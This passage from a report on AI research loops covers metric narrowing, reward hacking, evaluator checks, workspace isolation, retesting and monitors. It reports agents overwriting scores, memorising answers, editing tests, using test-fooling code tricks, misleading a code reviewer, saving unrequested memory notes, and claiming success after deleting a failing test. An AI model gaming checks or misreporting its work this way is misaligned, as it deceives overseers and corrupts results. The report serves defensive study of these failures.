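He and colleagues measured this narrowing over hundreds of rounds. They compared the text of the 20 most recent accepted edits and separately grouped the edits by purpose. The text stayed about as varied as before, but the number of active groups fell by 50 to 70%. They call this algorithmic mode collapse. It also appeared with two other language models as the agent and with a different code-editing tool.

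In the pretraining task, the first 50 or so rounds included changes to the optimiser, the architecture and the data. By round 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings. In one run, the agent lengthened the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, from 200 steps to 240 at round 257, then shortened it to 220 at round 289. The loop counted both edits as improvements.

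The audit and blind scores, which the agent never sees, measured how much of the gain carried over. For the mathematics task, the audit used science questions and harder mathematics problems, and the blind test used another set of word problems. Averaged over the four tasks, the ordinary loop's gain after 300 rounds was 44% as large on the audit scores as on the in-loop scores, and 41% as large on the blind scores.

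These percentages could be low just because the benchmarks differ. To check this, He and colleagues tested 12 edits from published training recipes, and on average 93% of their gain carried over. For eight edits they designed to help only on the loop's own data, the figure was 11%. This is good evidence that the ratio measures what it should, although they tested both kinds of edit only on pretraining.

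They also ran a version that drew its edits at random from a list the language model had written at the start. The table compares this version with the ordinary loop and with their remedy. The audited gains are the in-loop gains multiplied by the reported ratios. Pretraining gains are in nats per token, and the others are in percentage points.

| Task | Ordinary loop: in-loop, audited | Random edits: in-loop, audited | Remedy: in-loop, audited |
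|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.142, 0.058 | 0.073, 0.057 | 0.139, 0.108 |
| Following instructions | 8.9, 4.1 | 4.1, 3.3 | 8.8, 7.0 |
| School mathematics | 11.7, 4.4 | 5.6, 4.1 | 11.5, 8.5 |
| Prompt editing | 9.4, 4.6 | 5.0, 4.0 | 9.3, 7.6 |

The ordinary loop's in-loop gains were about twice those of random edits, but its audited gains were only slightly larger than those of random edits. Nearly all the extra improvement from letting the agent learn from its results was specific to the metric. These loops were not reward hacking by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, because their audited gains were still positive.

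The remedy, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling, adds three steps to the loop:

1. The agent proposes several edits, and the loop favours kinds that are rare among recent accepted ones. If 74% of those adjusted the optimiser and 5% changed the data, a new data edit gets about 15 times the weight of another optimiser edit.
2. The loop discards a proposal whose description closely resembles that of any of the last 200 accepted edits.
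3. If the in-loop and audited gains have moved too far apart, the audit gate restores the last version for which they were close.

With all three steps, 79% of the gain carried over to the audit scores and 74% to the blind scores, while the in-loop gain fell by less than 2%. The gate restored an earlier version about three times per run. The first two steps alone, which never use the audit scores, raised the share that carried over to the audit scores to 71%. This suggests that the narrowing causes part of the problem. The narrowing isn't the whole cause, because the gate alone raised the share to 67% and left most of the narrowing in place.

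Most of these results come from three runs per task on small models. In a single run of 1,000 rounds on the instruction task, the ordinary loop's audited share fell from 46% to 31%, so running longer did not fix the problem. Several agents might help if they start from different ideas, as Anthropic's parallel agents did.

### Predicting which change will help

As a loop accumulates successes, useful changes become harder to find. Ji and Ding examined public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code of published machine-learning papers. The share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% in the sixth and later rounds, and the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

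They then tested whether a language model could pick the better of two proposed changes before either was run. They collected 366 pairs from 39 tasks, most of which paired a change that had helped with one that had not. They showed the model each pair twice, in both orders, and counted its verdict only if the two answers agreed. Early in a run, its verdicts were right 82.8% of the time. Once the code included three or more successful changes, accuracy fell to 56.9%, not much better than chance. Yet the model's two answers agreed more often on the late pairs (85%) than on the early ones (76%).

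The comparison doesn't prove that accumulated successes cause the errors. Ji and Ding note that later decisions may involve different kinds of changes or be harder for other reasons. But the late pairs were still predictable with the right information. When the judge also saw a few similar earlier attempts and whether each had worked, its accuracy on the late pairs rose to 83.5%. Seeing a full history of the run raised it only to 70.8%.

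Rehearse is a method that uses a judge to choose one of several proposals before each training run. In the nanochat loop, it improved the score by 10.7% over 100 experiments, compared with 7.1% for an ordinary loop. The improvement was 8.4% when the judge chose without the record of past attempts, and 6.9% when the loop generated several proposals but always ran the first.

Those gains are on the metric the loop was optimising, so they don't show whether the models became more useful. This matters because Rehearse readily returns to familiar ideas. In one run, it raised weight decay, a setting that limits the size of a model's weights, from 0.2 to 0.35 in three steps, and the loop kept every step. The remedy from He and colleagues would tend to discourage such a sequence. Repeated tuning may well be the faster way to improve the loop's own score, but in their experiments a loop that mostly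 did such tuning lost more than half of its gain when evaluated on other tests.

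## Checking the metric and isolating the workspace before a run

Before the first experiment, a developer can change the metric, hide files from the agent and rewrite its instructions without throwing away any results. A few hours of checks then can prevent some of the failures described so far, such as memorised answers and edited evaluators.

### Scoring solutions of known quality

The simplest way to test a metric is to score solutions whose quality the developer already knows: a trivial one, a good one, and one that is useless by design but might still score well.

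In the Quran study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, the trivial program got the expected score of 2.0, but the answer key narrowly missed the perfect score of zero because of inconsistent labels. Both agents later flagged the same training recording as probably mislabelled and declined to fit it. After the researchers corrected that label, the answer key scored exactly zero.

Before a run, a developer can check the metric by submitting useless solutions. If one scores well, there is a gap between the metric and the goal. The gomoku developer, for instance, could have entered a conventional search program that ignored its neural network, and would have seen the high score before an agent found the trick. If a language model judges the answers, a developer can submit long answers with no content.

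Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran this kind of check for *ImpossibleBench*. They had a language model alter the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. They then ran the altered tests on the original correct solution and on the unmodified starting code, both of which should have failed. On tasks from real software projects, one of the two passed for 8.8% of the alterations that changed one expected value and 3.4% of those that added a contradictory test. The researchers removed these tasks.

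The developer also needs to know how much the score varies between seeds, because the margin for keeping an edit depends on it. Five runs give only a rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value, at 95% confidence. Twenty runs narrow this range to between 0.8 and 1.5 times, and take less than two hours if each experiment lasts five minutes.

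Finally, the developer can write down what result would be too good to believe. In the BaitBench task with random labels, no legitimate method can beat 50% except by luck. With 2,000 test rows, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so about one guess in 740 exceeds 53.4%. A loop that makes 100 independent guesses would exceed it in about 13% of sessions, so the threshold has to rise with the number of experiments. Raising it to 54.5% reduces the chance of a false alarm in such a session to about 0.3%.

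Few real tasks have a known upper limit on the score. For code that runs on a graphics processor, the chip's peak speed sets one. For tasks without a known limit, the developer might set the loop to pause if a single edit improves the score several times more than any previous edit.

### Agents with a broken evaluator

Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, tested what agents do when the metric is broken. In a loop modelled on autoresearch, the evaluator returned the same number for every model. Of the three OpenAI models used as the agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex reliably detected the fault. GPT-5.5 sometimes did so within 5 experiments, while GPT-5.3-Codex typically needed at least 20. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark never detected it, though crashes left it with only three runs.

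The two models that noticed tried to repair the evaluator before they overwrote the score. A lower score was better, so the loop accepted each false score as an improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex lowered the number a little at a time. GPT-5.5 set it to zero immediately, then to negative numbers and finally to minus infinity. It then returned to ordinary experiments, noting that no change could improve the score further.

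In a follow-up, the evaluator returned a fixed value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. None of the agents worked out that the score did not depend on the model, and none overwrote the score. GPT-5.5 noticed that chance affected the score, so it tried more seeds.

The noisy evaluator is the more dangerous of the two because its log looks normal. A session had time for about 50 experiments, and the lowest of 50 such scores averages 0.045 below the fixed value, which would look like respectable progress.

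A person could have found either fault in minutes by scoring an untrained model. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 8,192 tokens, its loss is 13 bits per token, or 3.25 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes. Either broken evaluator would have given it about the same score as a trained model.

### What a read-only evaluator leaves open

Saponati's agents could not edit the evaluator, but they could edit the training script that called it and saved the result, so an agent could replace the score after the evaluator returned it. To prevent this, the loop can run the evaluator itself on the saved model and write the score directly to its own log. Hambardzumyan and colleagues similarly scored candidates outside the agents' workspace.

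This protects the calculation of the score, but a submission can still be built to exploit the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also used three methods that work without any edit:

- The program recognises a particular test and returns the answer it expects.
- The program counts how often the test has called it and gives different answers to the same input.
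- The program returns an object that claims to be equal to whatever the test compares it with.

Read-only evaluators also failed to catch Codex's memorised verses and the shortcuts in BaitBench. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) adds that agents can come across weaknesses in other parts of the setup during ordinary exploration of the workspace, such as in the code that parses their output or a stray metadata file.

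Logs of the agent's commands don't close these gaps. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes agents that improve other agents for training models. Its system records every tool call and rejects some operations that could interfere with evaluation, but the paper acknowledges that these logs don't show everything that imported code can access. For example, a harmless-looking command can start a program that opens any file its account has permission to read.

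### Five rules from the Quran study

Askarbekuly and colleagues drew five rules from what went wrong in their own experiments:

1. Score the final program on data that the loop never touches. The first study had no such data.
2. Leave the correct answers out of the feedback. The first study's failure report printed them, and Codex wrote them into its programs.
3. Start each run in a fresh copy of the code with no history. An early Codex run in the second study worked in a git worktree, a separate folder that shares its version history with other folders. Through that history, the agent read the logs of the first study and the unfinished solution of a Claude run.
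4. Check the agent's long-term memory, settings and account for information that could pass between runs. Claude twice saved unrequested notes for future runs in its memory. They had no effect only because the researchers never reused a folder path.
5. Report the parts of the score separately, and write down predictions in advance. In the second study, one misjudged recording hid how well Codex's method transferred, which the researchers had not expected.

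The researchers threw out the contaminated runs and repeated them. Each new run got a copy of the code with a single commit and no test data on the disk.

They could not do the same for the first study, in which all six runs shared one version history. They argue that copying can't explain the hard-coded answers, because an agent that copied a Claude program would have copied a program without them. But a Codex run could have copied from an earlier Codex run, so the three Codex programs may not be fully independent examples of memorising. The published evidence doesn't suggest that such copying happened.

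None of the agents broke a written rule in these incidents. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that developers should block access technically instead of relying on instructions. Other projects have done this only partly. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agents ran with separate settings that hid the researcher's memories and past conversations. Their instructions also prohibited reading the folders of earlier runs, but no access control enforced this.

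Restricting agents' access late leaves doubts about earlier results. Before *RSI-Opt* restricted file access, two agents read example files that could compromise its held-out evaluation. The project removed an exposed line of descendants, but agents on other lines could read that line's scores and summaries of its changes. Information from the files might therefore have spread, though there is no evidence that it did. In the final setup, the agents' commands run without network access or passwords for outside services.

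### The search-discipline audit

Reporting the parts of a score separately helps only if it can change which edits the loop keeps. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, propose an audit in which a separate program, rather than the agent, decides which edits to keep. The developer first writes a contract that states what information a candidate may use, how the evaluator scores it and when the search may stop.

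For each serious candidate, the audit records which parts of the data improved, which got worse and which stayed the same, along with the change in each component of the score. It also asks what distinguishes the cases that improved from those that got worse, and requires a small test of that explanation. The candidate then gets one of five labels:

- a score winner, which has the best overall score but fails the detailed checks
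- a defended candidate, which passes both
- a trade-off, which repairs one part of the data and damages another
- an informative failure, which rules out a direction
- a rejected shortcut

A monitoring program starts the agent and controls its terminal. When an experiment has finished and its result files have stopped changing, the monitor sends a summary to a language model judge. Depending on the verdict, the monitor can demote a candidate that the agent accepted, or make the agent continue after it has declared itself finished. An instruction in the agent's prompt can't do either once the agent has stopped.

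Srinivasan and Paragiri tested the audit on a model that predicts how much land burns in different regions of the world. The contract prohibited rules for named regions, coordinates, outside data and lookup tables. In the clearest run, the agent produced two candidates with nearly equal overall scores, where higher is better:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal forest regions | Decision |
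|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Demoted |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The difference in overall score was within the noise, so an ordinary loop could easily have kept the candidate that made the boreal predictions much worse. In two other cases, the monitor made the agent keep searching when it would otherwise have stopped. One of those runs still ended with the original model.

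The evidence for the audit is limited. The main result comes from one run, and the researchers don't claim to know how often the audit changes an outcome. The judge and the agent both used GPT-5.5, so they may miss the same problems. One of the strongest candidates came from a run without the monitor.

A simpler rule in the contract, rejecting any candidate that lowered a region's score by more than 0.02, would have made the same choice between these two candidates. The aggressive one would have failed, and the gentler one would have passed on the boreal regions. The margin must be wide enough to limit false alarms, because a rule that checks 20 regions independently, each with a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, will reject 37% of harmless candidates. The audit's judge can weigh mixed results more flexibly, but a fixed rule takes less compute and doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

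### Forbidding reward hacking in the instructions

Developers can also tell the agent not to cheat. Prasad and colleagues found that this had little effect in BaitBench, but it worked much better in some other experiments.

In ImpossibleBench, every version of the instructions told agents not to edit the tests. The strictest also told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured cheating on ten kinds of task, such as working out where a photograph was taken when a nearby file contains the coordinates. They compared their normal instructions, which only implied that the agent should work honestly, with the same instructions plus "Don't cheat!" The table shows cheating rates in per cent. The CheatBench figures are averages across the ten task types, one of which measures sycophancy.

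| Benchmark | Agent | Weaker wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaitBench | Average of seven | 60.2 | 54.0 |
| ImpossibleBench, short programs | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench, software projects | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| ImpossibleBench, software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| CheatBench | GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 2.8 |
| CheatBench | Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0 | 13.1 |
| CheatBench | Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7 | 17.0 |
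| CheatBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9 | 58.9 |

A prohibition that works on one task may fail on another. GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating on short programs but still cheated in more than half of the larger projects. In CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated at a rate of 60% on mathematical research even with the warning, which is above its average. Wording also matters. When Phan and colleagues instead told Gemini to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, its score rose to 79.6%.

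Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted solution files and software bugs in text-based games for *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. An explicit ban reduced cheating in all five models they tested but didn't eliminate it.

A ban may work better if the agent also has another option when it gets stuck. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests, which rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong data. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs. A short instruction against reward hacking lowered this to 16.9%, and a policy document that named the forbidden actions lowered it to 9.7%. A tool for reporting faulty tests, without the policy, lowered it to 15.0%. The policy and the tool together lowered it to 5.3%, and all the models except two Gemini models stopped cheating entirely.

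Of the 19 cases of cheating that remained in 360 runs, 15 involved edits to the test files. Making those files read-only would have prevented the edits, although the agents might have found another way to cheat. The exact rates are uncertain because there were few problems, and they apply to tasks where faulty tests gave the agent a reason to cheat.

ImpossibleBench also tested letting agents stop and ask for human help. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate on software projects from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Autoresearch loops usually tell the agent never to stop, which removes this option, so the developer would have to add an explicit exception for a broken metric.

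The goal an agent is given can also lead it to cheat. In a chess experiment that Phan and colleagues repeated, the original instructions asked the agent to beat the best chess programs, which it could not do through its own play. Under these instructions, GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess engine in 90% of games. When the researchers changed that one sentence to ask about its ability against other players, the rate fell to 15%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

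Prohibitions take little effort to include in every run, and a developer can test whether the chosen agent obeys them by planting a shortcut in a practice task. A low cheating rate on this test doesn't justify leaving answers where the agent can read them.

### What the constraints cost

Some of these measures also make honest work harder. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because agents could no longer check their work against the tests. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

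A lower score under tighter rules can mean less cheating. In the small PostTrainBench trial by Prasad and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.7% when agents were told to log their experiments. But two of the three runs without that instruction had cheated, so the higher figure overstates what agents achieved honestly. To measure the instruction's real effect on accuracy, a developer has to compare honest runs or score runs with and without the instruction on data that the agents couldn't exploit.

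Gomez did this by separately checking whether each solution was correct. The models solved 50.6% of the problems without the policy and reporting tool and 52.5% with both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 9.2, so the combination may still modestly reduce the share of problems solved. The policy alone raised the cost of runs by 14%, but the policy and reporting tool together did not detectably raise it.

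## Retesting kept changes on new data and larger models

At the end of a research loop, the developer has a baseline, a final version and a list of kept changes. The gains recorded for those changes are probably too large. A retest measures how much of the improvement is real by using runs and data that did not influence which changes the loop kept.

### The order of the tests

1. Run the baseline and the final version again with fresh seeds, and disregard their old scores. If the difference disappears, the gain was luck.
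2. Remove the kept changes one at a time and rerun what is left. This exposes changes that do nothing, and harmful ones whose cost the larger gains hid.
3. Freeze the remaining version and score it once, alongside the baseline, on a test that nobody has used to select anything. A gain that shrinks here came partly from fitting the validation data, for example by memorising answers.
4. Compare the two versions on datasets from other sources, on larger models and in longer training runs. Other datasets can expose data shortcuts. Larger models and longer runs expose settings that help only under the loop's own limits.

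The removal tests come before the held-out test because choosing which changes to drop is another round of selection. The last step usually takes the most compute, so it makes sense to run it only on a version that has passed the others. All four steps need an evaluator that the agent could not have edited or exploited, since a program that relies on a bug in the scoring code will score well with every seed.

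### The number of seeds

Suppose the developer runs each version n times, and the score of a single run has standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a true gain δ to pass this threshold 80% of the time (a power of 80%), δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

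δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

The table shows the cost of comparing two versions. It uses the unrounded factor, 15.7.

| True gain | Runs of each version | Five-minute runs, one GPU | Day-long runs, one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 32 days |
| σ/2 | 63 | 10.5 hours | 126 days |
| σ/4 | 251 | 42 hours | 502 days |

Using more machines shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. Eight rented H100 GPUs cost about $24 an hour, so 32 day-long runs on them cost about $18,000 and 126 cost about $73,000.

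Many developers will settle for fewer runs. With three runs of each version, a true gain of σ is significant less than a quarter of the time, so failing such a retest is weak evidence that a change is useless. By contrast, OpenAI's contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes requires a new record to beat the old one by 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show that the improvement is significant at the 1% level. For a two-sided test at that level, the factor of 16 rises to 23.

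Testing all the kept changes together takes far fewer runs than testing one alone. If a loop kept 20 changes that each improve the score by σ/4, and their effects add up, the final version is 5σ better than the baseline. Three runs of each version would almost certainly be enough to detect that difference, whereas detecting the effect of a single change would take 251 runs of each version.

### Removing changes one at a time

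A removal test compares the final version with a copy that lacks one kept change, so testing 20 changes requires running 21 versions. At 16 runs per version, that makes 336 runs, about half as many as in Karpathy's original search, and takes 28 hours at five minutes per run. At 63 runs per version, it takes four and a half days. If each run took a day, even the smaller test would take 336 machine-days, so developers will normally have to do removal tests on the small model.

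Comparing 20 changes also makes a false result more likely. At the 5% level, a useless change looks significantly helpful 2.5% of the time, so 20 useless changes produce an average of one such result every two retests. To keep the chance of any false result across all 20 below 5%, the developer can test each change at the 0.25% level, which raises the factor from 16 to 30.

Removing several changes together saves runs. If the developer splits 20 changes into four groups of five and removes one group at a time, the test takes 80 runs instead of 336. However, a group that contains a helpful change and an equally harmful one will look useless.

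Changes can also have overlapping effects. Suppose two edits both correct a learning rate that is too low. Each one alone improves the score by 0.004 bits per byte, and together they improve it by 0.005. Removing either one from the final version worsens the score by only 0.001, so both may look useless when tested separately, but removing both worsens it by 0.005. The developer should therefore delete one change, then test the others against the shorter version.

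### Karpathy's changes on a deeper model

Karpathy announced in March 2026 that the roughly 20 changes from his two-day run were additive and transferred from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) and Blockchain.News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026). His evidence for the transfer is an 11% fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance.

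A loop like autoresearch measures each gain from the previous best score, so the logged gains always add up to the total improvement, whether or not the changes' effects are additive. To test additivity, a developer has to try each change separately on the baseline and compare the sum of those gains with the gain from all the changes together.

The leaderboard result measures only the combined effect of the changes, so it doesn't show which ones helped. This matters little for Karpathy's purpose, since he wanted a faster training recipe and got one. A developer who wants to reuse a single change in another project would need the removal tests.

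The retest on the larger model is noisy too. *DecoderStack d24*, a page on Hugging Face about another 24-layer nanochat model, cites five runs by Karpathy of the same 24-layer setup, with CORE scores that differed by up to 0.0153. That range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.0066 per run. If the five runs behind Karpathy's leaderboard entry were about as noisy, their average is more than four standard errors above the GPT-2 threshold, and a single run would have missed the threshold about 3% of the time.

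nanochat's rules ask for leaderboard entries that work at different model depths, which keeps out changes tuned for a single size. Sometimes a change transfers as a rule when its value doesn't. When Karpathy found that his default batch size, tuned on a 12-layer model, was too small for a 26-layer one, he made the code calculate the batch size from the depth.

In a post that Kahn quotes, he says he expects AI labs to let agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Testing at several scales also shows whether a gain is shrinking. Suppose a change improves the score by 0.010 bits per byte after 5 minutes of training, 0.006 after 20 and 0.0036 after 80. A single retest at 20 minutes would show a solid gain, but the gain falls by 40% each time the training time quadruples. If that trend continues, only about 0.001 will remain after a day.

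### Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) combined several of these tests in one large project. The paper first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, before the researchers revised and retitled it.

The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train harmful tendencies, or alignment failures, out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. They worked on ten of these failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

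Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results and a survey of the literature, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. A language model checked the code against the rules, which banned benchmark data and any training data written by the agent or a larger model. The target model then trained with this method for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising but never saw the test questions.

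The benchmarks had three roles:

- Three to five benchmarks per failure produced the score that the agents optimised.
- One held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested the same kind of failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing, the held-out test had the model use software tools.
- Three capability benchmarks, the same for every failure, tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions.

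For each optimised benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

closed fraction = (new score − baseline score) ÷ (1 − baseline score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 34%. If it fails to improve on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

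The best method for reducing deception, which closed 82% of the gap, trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. Some training examples planted a false statement in the prompt, and others were identical except that the statement was true. The model therefore had to learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

### What the capability check missed

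The evaluator rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any capability benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 60%, each interval extends about 7 points either way, so the two overlap until accuracy has fallen by nearly 14 points. Chen and colleagues put the smallest drop the check can detect at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that it can rule out only a collapse in capability.

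Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed the check. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance about one time in a thousand. The results aren't fully independent, because some of the failures share a target model, but the drops are still hard to attribute to chance. A direct test of the difference would have been stricter, with a threshold of a little under 10 points for the same 200 questions.

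### Held-out benchmarks, audits and larger models

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For each failure, the researchers then chose whichever of the leading methods had the best held-out score and ran two further tests on it. They note that this choice used the held-out benchmark as a validation set.

The first of the two tests was a behavioural audit with a tool called Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a scenario meant to provoke the failure and talked to the target model for one, three or five turns. Sonnet 4.6 also served as the judge, rating the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The model trained with the selected method scored better than the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

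In the second test, the researchers applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement persisted on the held-out benchmarks and, generally, in the audits. For power seeking, the larger model also came from a different developer, which makes the transfer more convincing. But the largest of these models had about 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model probably has.

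The audits also show how far the leaderboard score could be trusted. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking:

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception, audit rating | Prompt injection, audit rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

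Nearly all of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Searching from there to the top raised the score the agents optimised but did little or nothing for the audit rating. One method near the bottom improved the model's score on every deception benchmark but made the model significantly more deceptive in the audit. Chen and colleagues caution that eight methods are too few to tell whether the benefit stops growing at the middle or only slows.

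Optimising several benchmarks at once appears to have been essential. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, their winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so on the second it did worse than the untrained model. Three other teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, and their winners were on average no better than the untrained model on tests they had not optimised.

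### The comparison with 28 researchers

To get a human baseline, the team paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea, trained the target model with three seeds and scored the result the same way it scored the agents' methods.

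The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost $128 over that time, not counting the GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. The geometric mean makes the first problem worse, because a human idea that improved all but one of the benchmarks scored zero and its author could not fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The results are good evidence that a loop can search through many methods with few resources, but they don't show that the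 agents have better ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winner used the same core mechanism.

Thirty runs in which the agents started from one of the human ideas did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

### Cheating in 1,601 run records

Chen and colleagues had language models check the run records of all 1,601 proposed methods, and excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its code. Some records fell into more than one category.

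Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three of a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. Rerunning with fresh seeds would remove the advantage of the largest group. The true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4%, since the count includes only what the check found. The researchers also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

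### When the retest becomes part of the search

Every test in this procedure is another proxy. Chen and colleagues say that their own benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in use. They did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and their capability benchmarks would not detect damage to abilities such as writing code. A method can also pass on small models and fail on a production model, as one method from Anthropic's weak-to-strong study did.

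A retest also becomes less informative as people act on its results. Choosing the best of three methods by their held-out scores introduces a modest bias. If the three are equally good and the benchmark has 200 questions, the winner's score will be up to about 3 points too high on average. The problem grows if the developer goes back to the loop after a failed retest. A useless version has a 2.5% chance of passing a two-sided test at the 5% level, but if ten useless versions each get a fresh retest, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. If the retests reuse the same data, the developer can also overfit to it, as with any reused validation set.

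In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues used a Petri audit itself as the score to optimise. Twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to do better on ten safety measures at once. Because a model can look safer just by refusing more requests, the evaluator rejected any model that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the untrained one. This check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 points but failed the check, and the best model that passed scored 21.6.

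That model barely passed the check on needless refusals. Its rating was 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, but the evaluator accepted it because the lower end of the rating's confidence interval was exactly at the limit. Such a winner is to be expected after 340 scored submissions, because the search selects for models that refuse as much as the check allows and for models that got lucky measurements.

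The team used an audit in the same way when Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The loop selected that solution by its audit score, so 65% is a validation score, and an independent test would need an audit the loop had not used.

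A developer who expects to retest more than once can divide the reserved data into several parts before the first run and use a new part for each retest. Smaller parts make each test noisier. Splitting 2,000 questions into five sets of 400 raises the standard error of an accuracy near 50% from 1.1 to 2.5 points, so each retest will detect only larger gains.

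## Using language models to read the run's records

A retest can show that a gain holds up on new data, but not how the agent got it. To find that out, someone has to read the run record, which is the full log of the agent's reasoning, commands, outputs, code changes and scores.

The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the run's records. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one, the agent had to update a set of tests, failed to get one of them working and deleted it. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but told the user, with a tick beside the claim, that it had converted the tests.

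Scores can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues had an agent write benchmarks that other agents would find hard, so low scores counted as success. But a broken task or a faulty grader also produces low scores, so the researchers had a language model inspect each benchmark's files. It found faults that could not be identified from the scores. In one case, the files included notes that gave away the answers. In another, a file that the agent had cited as a book chapter was a copy of a website's home page.

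### What a monitor reads

A monitor is a language model that reads run records and flags suspected reward hacking. Each record starts with the task and the initial files. Each step then adds the agent's reasoning, its command and the output. Code changes appear as commands that edit files. The monitor may also get the scoring code, which helps it judge whether a command helped complete the task or only raised the score.

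The benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026) gives its monitor a one-page prompt that describes reward hacking and supplies the record. The monitor must return an explanation and a number from 0 to 100, the estimated probability that the user would want the case flagged. The developer then picks a threshold for flagging runs. A lower threshold catches more reward hacking but also flags more honest runs.

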